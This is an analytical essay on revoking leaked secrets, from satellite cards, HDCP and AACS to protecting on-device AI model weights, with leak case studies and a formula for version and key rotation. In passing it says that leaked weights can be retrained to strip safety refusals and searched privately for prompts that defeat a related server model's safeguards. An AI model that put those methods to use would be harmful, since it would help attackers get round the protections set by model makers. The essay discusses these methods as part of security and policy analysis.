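**Satellite cards.** A satellite broadcaster can't control who receives its signal, so it scrambles the channels and gives each subscriber a smart card, which slots into the receiver and holds the secrets for unscrambling them. If pirates learn to copy or alter the cards, the broadcaster can post a new kind to every subscriber and then stop transmitting anything the old cards can use. The American broadcaster DirecTV went through several generations of cards this way. In January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, it also disabled many altered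 cards with a satellite signal.

Replacing the cards is slow and expensive, but it shuts out everyone who depends on the old ones, including people who never update anything voluntarily. It also suits broadcasters because many subscribers pay to watch football matches live, and a pirate with only an outdated card and old recordings can't show them live matches.

Intel designed High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) to stop people from recording the picture as it travels along the cable to the screen. Each device has a public key and a matching private key. When a player and a television connect, they exchange public keys, and each combines the other's public key with its own private key. Both get the same secret number, which they use to encrypt the picture. This works only if both private keys came from the central authority, which computes them from a single master key.

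In September 2010 somebody published the HDCP master key. The news broke on 14 September, and Intel confirmed two days later that the key was genuine, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. Freedom to Tinker's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explained that anyone could now calculate the private key for any public key. An eavesdropper could therefore decrypt the signal, and an unlicensed manufacturer could make devices that every television would accept.

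HDCP had a procedure for revoking keys, as CDRinfo's *HDCP 'Master Key' Leaked Online* (2010) noted. It was useless against the master key leak, because a manufacturer whose keys were blacklisted could calculate another valid set at no cost. Changing the master key would have required changing the keys inside every licensed player and television. The industry had had nine years to prepare, since Crosby and colleagues had warned in 2001 that an attacker could reconstruct the master key from a modest number of device keys.

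Intel offered no technical repair. According to TechSpot, it said that several hundred licensees would keep using HDCP and that the law provided remedies against anyone selling a device to bypass it. The replacement was HDCP 2, which used different cryptography and required customers to have new equipment.

Even so, the leak seems to have done the studios little harm. *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) quoted a news report's argument that exploiting the leak required custom hardware, whereas anyone could run a program to break DVD encryption. Film pirates also had little need to copy video from the cable when they could already copy the disc. Freedom to Tinker also predicted little effect on consumers, arguing that HDCP had mainly served to control who could make compatible equipment.

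### Streaming services

Revocation should be much easier for a streaming service than for discs, though recent experience with PlayReady has been less encouraging. The player must request a key from a server every time a customer starts a film, so the service can refuse a compromised device on the day it learns of the problem. It also has no old discs to worry about.

A PlayReady device identifies itself to the server with a certificate, a signed file showing that it is a licensed player. In 2022 the commercial research lab Security Explorations showed that it could download films from the broadcaster Canal+ by using the identity of a Canal+ set-top box. Microsoft agreed that the box's certificate should be treated as compromised. The revocation took effect on 12 August 2024, two years after Microsoft learned of the problem. The lab got its demonstration working again in less than an hour,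 according to Security Explorations' *Microsoft Warbird and PMP*.

The licence server for the set-top boxes also accepted certificates from Windows PCs, so the lab could use one of those instead. Microsoft didn't regard this as a bug. The Windows certificates would have been difficult to revoke, because those the lab examined had no expiry date and only zeros in the field meant to distinguish devices. Revoking them all would have cut off a huge number of paying viewers. The lab gave Microsoft its full research on Windows in November 2024. It reports that one of its attacks still worked on Windows 10 in October 2025, with the end-of-life update installed.

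Security Explorations wanted Microsoft to pay for this work, so it had a reason to stress how serious the problem was. Amazon told SecurityWeek that it had no evidence of anyone using the technique against Prime Video.

A more public leak followed in the summer of 2025, when a GitHub account called Widevineleak posted a list of PlayReady certificates. Some belonged to SL3000, the hardware-based security level that protects films in 4K, and others to the weaker, software-based SL2000. Microsoft had GitHub remove the SL3000 certificates and two copies of the collection, according to TorrentFreak's *PlayReady DRM Leak Triggers Microsoft Takedown and Amazon Account Suspensions*. The SL2000 certificates were still online when the article appeared at the end of July. A takedown does not remove copies people have already saved.

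Amazon could also suspend customers. TorrentFreak saw an email closing a Prime Video account indefinitely for breaking the rules on circumvention, and linked the closure to use of the leaked certificates. A disc publisher can't do this because it doesn't know who is watching. If Amazon identifies the right accounts, only people who used the certificates lose access, and everyone else can keep watching on the same model of television.

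Changing the servers takes longer. Microsoft released new PlayReady server software on 4 September 2025 and gave its partners six months to install it, twice the notice that disc-player makers received in 2007. Axinom, which provides PlayReady licensing to video services, installed it in November, according to the release notes in its *PlayReady API*. In August it had added a way to block individual users, and in February 2026 it added error codes for revoked players. Axinom gives no reason for these changes, and they may have nothing to do with the leak.

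In January 2022, a dispute over copying tools centred on Widevine, Google's equivalent of PlayReady. An account named Widevinedump had posted scripts for downloading films from Disney+, Netflix, Amazon and others, and the studios' trade association asked GitHub to remove them. They disappeared at about the same time, but TorrentFreak (2022) couldn't tell whether GitHub or the account's owner had taken them down. Removing the scripts made them harder to find but revoked no keys, and copies already downloaded would still run.

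### Whether a delay is worth paying for

In December 2006, before the first revocation, Schneier (2006) called copy protection "inherently futile" in *AACS Cracked?* and expected at best an endless arms race, though he was curious to see how the recovery system would perform. Freedom to Tinker was nearly as pessimistic after the April updates, citing experience that people who analyse software always beat those who try to obscure it if they are willing to work hard. The blog argued that if attackers needed only a few weeks to break each new version, AACS LA would be almost as well off leaving the leaked keys valid.

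Doherty thought the critics were wrong to blame the encryption. He said that it was intact and that the attacks had exploited badly protected programs, so AACS LA could change the keys as a householder changes the locks after leaving the keys in the street. He was right about the encryption, but it mattered more to a studio whether its new film would be safe from copying for a few weeks. In May 2007, new films did not get those few weeks of protection.

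The value of those weeks is easier to measure for computer games. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 games that used the copy protection Denuvo and came out on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. The time crackers took to defeat the protection varied widely. Volckmann found that neither price nor user ratings explained which games were cracked sooner, according to heise online's *Games*. He could therefore treat the timing as close to random and compare games cracked early with games that stayed protected. He used Steam reviews and player counts as stand-ins for sales, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*.

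A game cracked in its first week lost about 20% of the total revenue it would have earned with its protection intact. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) puts the loss at 5% for a crack after six weeks and close to zero after twelve. Delaying a crack by six weeks therefore prevented about three quarters of the loss. Reports of the overall average differ, with heise online giving a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks, and Slashdot giving 19%.

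These estimates come from indirect sales data, for games whose publishers thought protection worth buying. They are still strong evidence that protection can be useful even if someone will eventually break it. Volckmann advised using Denuvo for about three months and then removing it, because by then it protects almost no revenue and many players dislike it.

Nobody can guarantee the delay, however. In October 2017, Slashdot's *Denuvo's DRM Now Being Cracked Within Hours of Release* listed several major games whose protection crackers had broken within a day, including *FIFA 18* and *Middle-earth: Shadow of War*.

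The figures are also too favourable when applied to discs, because crackers have to defeat Denuvo separately for each game, while one player's keys open every film on sale. Suppose AACS LA changes the keys every 90 days and attackers need three weeks to extract new ones. A film released on the day of the change gets three weeks of protection, and one released 20 days later gets one day. Films released in the remaining 69 days get none. That schedule would justify Freedom to Tinker's pessimism, even if three weeks would be valuable to any one film. Attackers with a spare key, like SlySoft's, wouldn't need the three weeks.

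## Why a copied model stays usable

Revoking keys never recovered a film that had already been copied, and a leaked AI model cannot be recovered either. The two cases differ in how much the owner has left to protect after the leak.

### What the next release is worth

A studio can stop a player from playing new discs because the player needs key data from each one. The maker of an AI model can't disable a copy this way, because whoever runs it needs nothing more from the maker.

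The maker can still refuse to supply the next version, but the holder of a copy loses much less this way than someone who is denied a new film. People want a new film in addition to the ones they already have, and a pirated *Transformers* is no use to somebody who wants to see *Spider-Man*. People want the next version of a model to replace the last one, because it mostly does the same jobs better, so someone who keeps the old version misses mainly the improvement.

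Suppose that every film is worth 100 to a viewer, that version 1 of a model is worth 100 to a user, and that version 2 is worth 110. A pirate shut out of the second film loses the full 100, while someone who has version 1 and is shut out of version 2 loses only 10, which is also the most they would pay to upgrade. In general, if version *n* is worth *u<sub>n</sub>*, a person with version 1 who is shut out of version *n* loses only *u<sub>n</sub>* − *u*<sub>1</sub>. This loss grows as the versions improve, but only for jobs where the improvement matters, which may not include writing fraudulent messages.

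Some models, such as a bank's face check, are closer to films, because a thief needs the current version.

Anyone who extracts a model's weights also gets the whole product at once. They can give the model any input, fine-tune it (retrain it on new examples) or build it into something else, whereas everyone who copies a film gets the same pictures. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that once people have downloaded a model, they can do all this and pass the model on without the developer seeing or influencing what they do. A leaked player key also opened many films at once, but it didn't open films released after the next change of keys.

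### Companies that publish their weights

Some companies release their models' weights on purpose, as OpenAI did with two models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could retrain the models to bypass their safety refusals, and that OpenAI could then not add protections "or to revoke access". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, states that released weights "cannot be recalled". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) states that a developer can normally reduce access to a model over time by retiring it, but cannot undo the release of its weights.

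A leak can be worse than a planned release, because the maker may not have prepared for it. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data. It then retrained the larger model, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, and its safety advisers concluded that the retrained model stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability. A company that never intended to publish a model has less reason to do this work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen weights carry much the same risks as published ones, "but potentially without any of the mitigations".

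### Gemini Nano on Hugging Face

In 2024 somebody copied the weights of Gemini Nano, Google's browser model, out of a test version of Chrome. They posted the weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, under the title *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*. The poster denied owning the model and linked to Google's usage policy. The page was still up in July 2026, and nothing on it suggests that Google ever asked for its removal.

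Other people posted copies too. oongaboongahacker's repository *Gemini-Nano* still listed a 1.78-gigabyte file in March 2025. In January 2026, SanFengLee's *Upload 6 files* proposed adding files to another repository, whose name describes its contents as Gemini Nano from Chrome.

Google hasn't explained its apparent inaction, but a takedown would have achieved little because anyone could get the model by installing Chrome. Google had also moved to a newer version, and the file Android Authority described in May 2026 was roughly twice the size of the 2024 one. Hugging Face doesn't count downloads of the 2024 copy, so nobody outside the company can tell how many people took it. No well-known model appears to descend from it. Hobbyists had little reason to build on it when Google was giving away Gemma, a separate family of models with weights that anyone could download and modify.

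### Three earlier leaks

The older cases involve models that people wanted more. None was taken from a customer's phone, but what happened to the copies afterwards doesn't depend on how they leaked.

The company Anlatan launched NovelAI's image generator, which specialised in Japanese animation, on 3 October 2022. Hackers stole the model files and released them, according to Genius-Society's *NovelAI Mirror*, a Chinese page that offers a copy. By 12 November Anlatan was sending Google copyright complaints about people distributing the files through shared notebooks, which are documents that run code on Google's computers. The complaints appear in *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a Hugging Face thread about whether another image model infringed Anlatan's copyright. In one, Anlatan said that Google's form would not accept the address of the notebook it wanted to report.

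At the end of November, Anlatan (2022) asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove a repository that linked to the leaked software, along with 23 copies of the repository that other users had made. Anlatan said this was the second time it had caught the same user.

The model remained available after all this. In September 2025, almost three years later, Hugging Face still listed a 4.27-gigabyte file labelled "NovelAI Leak" in SurpassHR's *ModelBackup*. Genius-Society writes that many of the packages people installed to generate images at home were built on the stolen model, with a free program as the interface.

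In August 2024, NovelAI published the weights of what it called its "oldest anime model" for research and personal use, as its *nai-anime-v1-full* records. An anonymous community guide, *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, identifies the leaked model as that first version and explains that the third version, released in November 2023, used a newer design and made larger images. If the guide is right, Anlatan went from pursuing copies of the leaked model across the internet to giving it away in less than two years.

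On 24 February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. A week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that users promptly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and that Meta filed takedown requests. But the 4chan link used BitTorrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from each other's computers, so there was no central copy to remove. CyberScoop found the model easy to download within days.

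The same month, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, free software that could run the smaller versions on an ordinary laptop. Meta released the weights of the next generation, Llama 2, to the public that July.

In January 2024 an unknown user posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, in most of the tests people ran it matched or beat the best model that the French company Mistral had published. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was his company's. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model.

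Mensch proposed a change to the repository's description under the title *Might consider attribution*. He didn't ask for the copy to be removed, and it was still there in April 2025.

Users in that thread noted that others had converted the leaked model's compressed weights back into a format suitable for further training. This doesn't restore the precision lost in compression, but it makes the model easier to modify. One user then made a larger model without any training. The original passes its input through 80 layers in sequence, and *miqu 1 103b GGUF* stacks layers 1–40, 21–60 and 41–80 to give 120, repeating half of the original layers. Another model, *miquliz 120b GGUF*, alternates blocks of layers from the leaked model with blocks from a different one. Both were still listed in August 2026. By May 2026 the hosting company Featherless was offering a third descendant, *Midnight Miqu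 70B v1.0*, for creative writing, with a note warning customers that it derived from a leak.

The maker of the 103-billion-parameter version credits Mistral and urges readers to use Mistral's "newer, better, official models" instead. This is good advice for most people, and it shows that a copy can remain available long after it has stopped being the best choice.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. This seems to conflict with the NovelAI case, unless the report refers only to the leading laboratories. More recently, Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), but these were program instructions, not model weights.

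### What a takedown notice can do

A takedown notice is a letter asking a website's operator to remove material in which the sender claims copyright. Most notices invoke an American law under which an operator that ignores them risks liability. They therefore work on copies hosted by large public websites with legal departments.

A takedown notice can work quickly and on a large scale. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) went to GitHub on 20 March, 17 days after the leak, and named only one repository. Meta's agent added that most or all of the copies other users had made of it appeared to infringe as well. Under its rule for cases with more than 100 copies, GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. Anlatan had fewer than 100 copies to deal with, so it had to list each one by name, and GitHub gave some or all of the owners a chance to make changes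 before disabling anything.

Removing a model from the big sites makes it harder to find. *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still get a copy that somebody has saved or posted elsewhere. The owner can also sue a company that openly sells access to the model, even if the file is widely available online. That may be most of what the owner needs to limit the commercial loss, but it does very little to stop a fraudster with a copy on a laptop.

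### What a legal recall can do

The European Union's AI Act goes further than copyright law. Under *Article 93* (AI Act Service Desk), the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk the model poses, the Commission can make that offer binding.

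The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk to the Union. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts for these evaluations and ask for access to the model, including its source code.

All these requests go to the provider, which can act only on copies it controls. With an on-device model, it might control many. Google put Gemini Nano on customers' computers through Chrome and could presumably use Chrome to remove it. Google told Android Authority in May 2026 that it was adding a setting that lets users delete the file themselves. A recall through Chrome would remove the model from nearly every honest customer's computer, but would not delete a copy that someone had saved in another folder.

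The Act's definition of supply leaves a further gap. According to SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, making a model available on the market means supplying it in the Union "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or for free. This excludes a hobbyist who runs a leaked copy at home, and the Commission has no power over a foreign website with no business in Europe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing the misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest because the risks cross borders once the weights are out.

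Article 93 is still useful before a leak or during a staged release. If the Commission stops a company from shipping a dangerous model to a hundred million phones, no one can extract the model from those phones.

### How soon a free model catches up

If nobody can recall a leaked model, it matters how long the copy gives its holder something they couldn't get legally for free. That depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and in 2026 the gap was small.

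Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines many tests into a single index of ability. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using Epoch AI's data from 2025, had put the gap at about a year.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and measured the lag in days. For each open-weight model, he found the date when a public closed model first reached the same score. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched the score of a version of Anthropic's Claude from 64 days earlier. By 3 December, no better open-weight model had been released, so the lag had grown by 29 days to 93. Several earlier flagship open-weight models were roughly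 two to six months behind at release.

If a thief had taken that version of Claude on the day it was released, then for about two months they would have had a model that nobody could download. After that, anyone could have downloaded one with the same score, with documentation and no legal trouble. The thief would have gained more by stealing an unreleased model, since, as Raschka points out, laboratories may reach these scores privately before they do so in public.

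His figures also show how much the gap depends on a few publishers. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December. Without Kimi and any other Chinese model ahead of Ergo, the lag would have been almost twice as long. If companies stopped publishing weights altogether, a stolen model would keep its advantage until somebody started publishing again.

On-device models start out much further behind the best models because they have to fit on a phone or an ordinary computer. A copy therefore competes with free models that may be many times larger. Good free models also run on modest equipment. Epoch AI calculated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run open-weight models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular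 tests, so the real gap may be somewhat longer.

OpenAI's free gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion of them at a time, much like Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced, the phone model described at the start. Unless Apple's model is much better, a stolen copy would add little to what people have been able to download since 2025.

Muffett, a security engineer, takes the argument furthest in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*. He compares weights to the source code of Unix, an operating system that AT&T licensed to universities under strict restrictions. From about 1975 to 1995, programmers passed copies around anyway, and having one brought some prestige. Then Linux, a free replacement, became good enough that hardly anyone cared about the secret version. Muffett expects people to lose interest in secret weights in the same way, and thinks a company does better to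 publish openly and stay ahead of its rivals by inventing faster.

He is persuasive about the commercial loss, and his account fits both NovelAI's decision to publish its old model and Meta's change of course after LLaMA. But AT&T didn't have to worry that someone would use a copy of Unix to make a biological weapon. If a model could help with that, even a few months in the wrong hands could be far too long, and the arrival of an equally capable free model would add to the danger.

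The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what people could already do. OpenAI assessed this for gpt-oss-120b and found that, on most of the biological evaluations, at least one existing open model came close to a deliberately retrained version of gpt-oss-120b. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, however, reports that the same research concluded the release could add new biological-risk capabilities. The two accounts are compatible if the addition was small. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small additions can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable compared with the previous model.

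The marginal risk from a leaked model falls over time, but the total harm doesn't necessarily fall with it. A fraudster who has used the model for four months can continue after a free equivalent appears, though the fraud no longer depends on the leak.

A leaked copy can also help attackers find weaknesses in the maker's other models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, because they can study the open model without the provider's controls and monitoring. If a company's phone model and its server model share a design and training data, someone with the phone model could search it in private for prompts that defeat its safeguards, then try them on the server. An unrelated free model would probably be a poorer guide, however capable it was. The maker would have to test how well this works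 between any particular pair of models.

### How an old copy can improve

A copied model will perform as well in five years as it does today, because its weights don't wear out. People can often get more out of it as they learn how to use it.

Part of the improvement comes from letting the model do more work before it answers. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to reason at low, medium or high effort, and to use tools such as a web browser and a program for running code. The smaller model's scores, all from one set of weights, vary enormously:

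| Test (% correct) | Low effort, no tools | High effort, no tools | High effort, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 37.1 | 91.7 | 98.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 56.8 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 4.2 | 10.9 | 17.3 |

OpenAI built these options in, so the table doesn't measure what outsiders added later. It shows how badly someone could underestimate a copied model if they tried it only in its quickest mode. Tools also make up for a model's age. The gpt-oss models know nothing of events after June 2024, but with a browser they can look up later ones.

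Retraining can raise an old model's abilities too. In Epoch AI's data, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, published in September 2024, scored 47% on GPQA Diamond. Four months later another Chinese company, DeepSeek, published a version of Qwen of the same size that it had trained on answers from its own much stronger model, R1, and this version scored 62%. On that test, the retraining took a model from just below OpenAI's GPT-4o to the level of o1-mini, a later OpenAI model built for reasoning.

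Later improvements can take a released model well beyond the capabilities found in its first safety tests, a potential that *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls a capability overhang. The same applies to a stolen model, so a company that assesses a leak by testing the model as it was on the day it leaked may underestimate what its holders will be able to do with it a year later.

But people who improve an old model can usually start from a newer one instead. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's version, Alibaba published a new Qwen model of about the same size that scored 66.8%, and by July the Korean company LG had one at 74%. A leaked copy can therefore get better every year and still fall further behind. Someone choosing a model to build a business on cares only how it compares with the others. A fraudster, however, might need only a fixed level of ability, and newer models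 make no difference once the copy reaches it.

A model's maker can partly limit how capable a copy becomes, but only before the model ships. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which removing harmful examples from the training data prevented malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it could also remove some useful abilities. Retraining can remove a model's safety refusals, but a thief who wants to add knowledge the model never learned must first find it elsewhere.

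## Replacing the model and its keys with each version

A maker that can't recall a leaked model can still use version rotation, periodically replacing the model on its customers' devices and encrypting each new version under new keys. Someone who extracted the old version must then extract the new one too, or keep using a copy that slowly goes out of date. The benefit depends on how quickly attackers extract each version and how quickly exclusive possession of it loses value.

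In early 2007, before AACS LA had revoked any players, the Princeton computer scientists Ed Felten and Alex Halderman published a simple formula on Freedom to Tinker. The formula combined those two speeds to forecast the contest over film discs.

### A race between breaks and fading value

Felten and Halderman first defined the most that protection could be worth. They took the revenue a studio would earn if nobody could defeat AACS and subtracted the revenue it would earn if AACS had no effect. The result can be negative, because a disc that honest buyers can't play will sell fewer copies. They couldn't play their own HD DVDs on their computers because AACS's rules rejected the video cards. They assumed a positive figure, since a studio that lost money on encryption would not use it.

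This value is highest on the day a film comes out and then declines as exp(−*t*/*L*), where *t* is the time since release. It falls to 37% of its starting rate after a time *L*, and to 14% after 2*L*. Attackers break a new player once every *C* on average. Breaks happen at random with the same chance each day, so an attacker who has worked for a month without success is no more likely to succeed the next day than one who has just started.

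Suppose the attacker publishes each break at once. If the next break comes at time *T* after a film's release, the studio has by then collected this share of the protection's value:

(1/*L*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> exp(−*t*/*L*) d*t* = 1 − exp(−*T*/*L*)

Since *T* is random, the studio's expected share is 1 − E[exp(−*T*/*L*)], where E stands for the average over all the values *T* could take. With breaks arriving at random, the waiting time has the density (1/*C*) exp(−*T*/*C*), so that average is

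(1/*C*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> exp(−*T*/*C* − *T*/*L*) d*T* = (1/*C*) / (1/*C* + 1/*L*) = *L*/(*C* + *L*)

Subtracting this from 1 gives the protected share, ***C*/(*C* + *L*)**. If *C* and *L* are equal, the studio keeps half of what perfect protection would have earned it.

Felten and Halderman had no good data for either number. They guessed that *C* would fall to weeks while *L* would be months, which they called bad news for AACS. One reader thought their *L* was too long, because no DVD in Billboard's top ten had been there for more than five weeks, which suggested an *L* of two or three weeks. If attackers needed three weeks for each break, the studios would then keep half the value or more, so the same formula can give quite different forecasts.

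The share also depends on the assumption of a steady daily chance. If every break took exactly *C*, the share would be 1 − exp(−*C*/*L*), or 63% when *C* and *L* are equal.

### Holding a break back

Felten and Halderman found that an attacker who has broken a player should wait until a "release window" has passed before using the break. Using it allows AACS LA to blacklist the player, and a break published the day after the last blacklisting would affect hardly any new films. Waiting puts more new films on sale, and the attacker can then use the break against all of them. If the attacker waits too long, though, the earliest of those films will already have earned most of their money.

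This hardly changes the outcome for the studio, whose share is still about *C*/(*C* + *L*). The blog post doesn't show the calculation. If *C* and *L* are equal and the attacker holds only one break at a time, a direct calculation gives a best window of about two thirds of *C*, which lowers the studio's share from 50% to 48%.

In 2007 SlySoft used its spare key right away, before the new discs had officially reached the shops. It had customers who wanted to copy the latest releases, whereas the attacker in the model only wants to cost the studios money.

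AACS LA also had a reason to hold off on blacklisting a broken player. The attacker may have published the keys to only some of the old discs. As Freedom to Tinker explained in another post, the authority must weigh the protection the remaining old discs still have against the new releases it could protect by blacklisting the player. Attackers who understand this can publish keys just slowly enough to keep the player from being blacklisted.

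A maker of AI models could face a similar choice. Someone who privately sells access to a stolen model has a good reason not to post its weights online. When the maker releases a better version, access to the old one sells for much less, and the seller may post the weights after all. That would cost the maker little money, but many more people could misuse the model.

Secrecy also helps a thief whose extraction method will work on the next version, because publishing the method would prompt the maker to fix the flaw. So the absence of a public leak is weak evidence that nobody can extract the model.

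### Applying the formula to weights

Felten and Halderman wrote only about discs. The figures below come from a new calculation that applies their formula to AI models. They show only the rough scale and are not a forecast.

The calculation sets *L* to four months, which is how far the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on average in early 2026. This assumes that a maker's advantage fades as fast as free substitutes arrive. The other columns of the table show the results if the loss from a leak fades more slowly.

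| Average time to a new extraction (*C*) | Share protected if *L* is 4 months | If *L* is 1 year | If *L* is 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 11% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 4 months | 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 12 months | 75% | 50% | 9% |

The first column shows the commercial case. Protection gains a maker very little if each version is extracted within two weeks, but if extraction takes four months, the maker keeps half the value, even though every version eventually leaks. *Code Renewability for Native Software Protection*, by Abrath, Coppens and colleagues (2020), applies the same standard to ordinary software, counting a protection as successful if it delays attackers long enough for the provider to make a healthy profit.

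These percentages can mislead, because they are shares of an amount that also depends on *L*. Suppose a maker's models take four months to extract. If free models caught up in two months instead of four, the maker's protected share would rise from 50% to 67%, but protection would earn it the equivalent of only 1⅓ months at the first day's rate, down from two. If a free model were already as good on the day of release, protection would earn the maker almost nothing.

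For misuse, *L* may be longer than any value in the table. If a fraudster can do as much harm with the copy in its fifth year as in its first month, *L* grows without limit and the protected share tends to zero. Making extraction take four months longer still spares people four months of that fraud, but the fraud can then go on indefinitely. The bank's face check remains an exception, because a thief needs the current version.

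Ian G (2007), in *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, objected that the 2007 model seemed to assume all revenue stops once somebody announces a crack, which had not happened with DVDs. This partly misunderstands the model, because its formula covers only the revenue that depends on protection. A reader of the blog put the objection more precisely, arguing that if broken protection were worth nothing, the studios would have had no reason to keep using CSS, which anyone could defeat. He proposed dividing the value into a part that even weak protection secures, because most people won't go to any trouble to get around it, and a part that needs unbroken protection. Only the second part would follow *C*/(*C* + *L*).

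The first part could be large for a model built into a phone. Few owners would install a leaked copy of a model their phone already runs, and a company with lawyers would probably pay for a licence. The formula fits best where buyers have the skills to run a leaked copy and are hard to sue.

### The interval between versions

The formula covers a single release from its first day, but a maker also has to decide how often to release a new version. If the interval between versions is *P* and each extraction takes one month, the newest version is exclusive for one month in every *P*. That is 8% of the time with yearly releases and 33% with releases every three months.

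If extraction takes a month on average but its timing is random, as in the 2007 model, an attacker will sometimes succeed in the first week and sometimes fail to finish before the next version arrives. The share of time that the current version remains unextracted is then (*C*/*P*)(1 − exp(−*P*/*C*)), where *C* is the average extraction time and *P* is the time between versions.

| Interval between versions (*P*) | Newest version exclusive if extraction always takes one month | If it takes one month on average |
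|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8% | 8% |
| 3 months | 33% | 32% |
| 1 month | 100% | 63% |

Even in the bottom row the attacker trails by only one version, and loses nothing already held.

More frequent releases don't necessarily increase the maker's average lead, either. Suppose a model's score on some test rises by one point a month, and a thief needs a month to extract each new version. With yearly releases, each version is 12 points better than the last and the thief lacks it for one month in 12, so the lead averages one point over the year. With quarterly releases, each version is 3 points better and the thief lacks it for one month in three, so the lead again averages one point. Either way, the average lead equals the improvement the maker can make in the time an extraction takes.

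Shorter intervals do force the attacker to carry out four extractions a year instead of one. That may stop someone motivated by money, and Abrath and colleagues mainly target such attackers, trying to make them expect a loss. For the bank's face check, the improvement from 8% to 33% holds, provided that old fakes don't fool the new version.

### New keys inside old code

All these figures assume that the attacker has to start again with each version. New keys alone don't ensure this, just as they didn't for the disc-playing programs of 2007. According to Abrath and colleagues, customised attack scripts work well as long as the software they operate on stays the same.

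Suppose the first extraction takes four months and the attacker's tools can then extract each later version in two weeks. If *L* is four months, the protected share drops from 50% to 11%, even though the maker changes the keys every time.

Apple lets outside developers encrypt their Core ML models. Pastuszak found that a phone's request for a model's key includes a key identifier, the model's name and the developer's team, so different models can have different keys. But FairPlay, Apple's encryption system, delivers all the keys and decrypts all the models. If somebody found a general way to extract models from FairPlay, encrypting the next version under a new key would not protect it until Apple repaired FairPlay.

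Abrath and colleagues built a system, ASPIRE, that replaces the code as well. It removes selected pieces of an app's code and data before release and keeps them on a server, which sends them to the app while it runs. The server can also order the app to discard a piece and fetch a different version that does the same job, so an attacker who built a tool around the old version has to analyze the new one. Because the server decides when to do this, the attacker sees each order but not the rules behind it. An attacker could save the old pieces and keep running those, so the system is meant to work alongside another that checks which code the app is using.

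ASPIRE assumes that the app is always online. An on-device model is meant to work offline, so its maker may have to renew the protection less often, for example by rebuilding the protection code for each new version and including it in the download.

Downloading a new version of the model doesn't replace the chip that protects it. Abrath and colleagues warn that a flaw in hardware protection is typically very hard or impossible to fix, so every system that depends on it stays vulnerable. People keep phones for years, so one such flaw could expose every version of the model those phones receive.

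The keys can also be changed without changing the model. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) describes a system that scrambles a model by reordering and rescaling the weights in each layer. The secret instructions for undoing this range from tens of kilobytes to just under a megabyte for the models studied. To rotate the keys, a protected environment restores the original order, chooses new instructions and scrambles the model again, without any retraining. Each file carries a version number, and the device does not load outdated files.

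Encrypting the same weights with a new key helps if a thief has only an encrypted file, because the maker's loading program refuses to load old files. A thief who has the decrypted weights does not need that program and already has the model in the new file. To make the stolen copy out of date, the maker also has to change the weights.

### Keeping the keys of different versions apart

Old device keys must not open new model files. If each phone has one permanent key that is used to deliver every version, an attacker who extracts that key can open all future releases until the maker notices. Keys extracted from an AACS player likewise open new discs while the leak goes undetected. Because phones go online, a model's maker can instead encrypt each version under a fresh key and have each phone generate a new secret to receive it.

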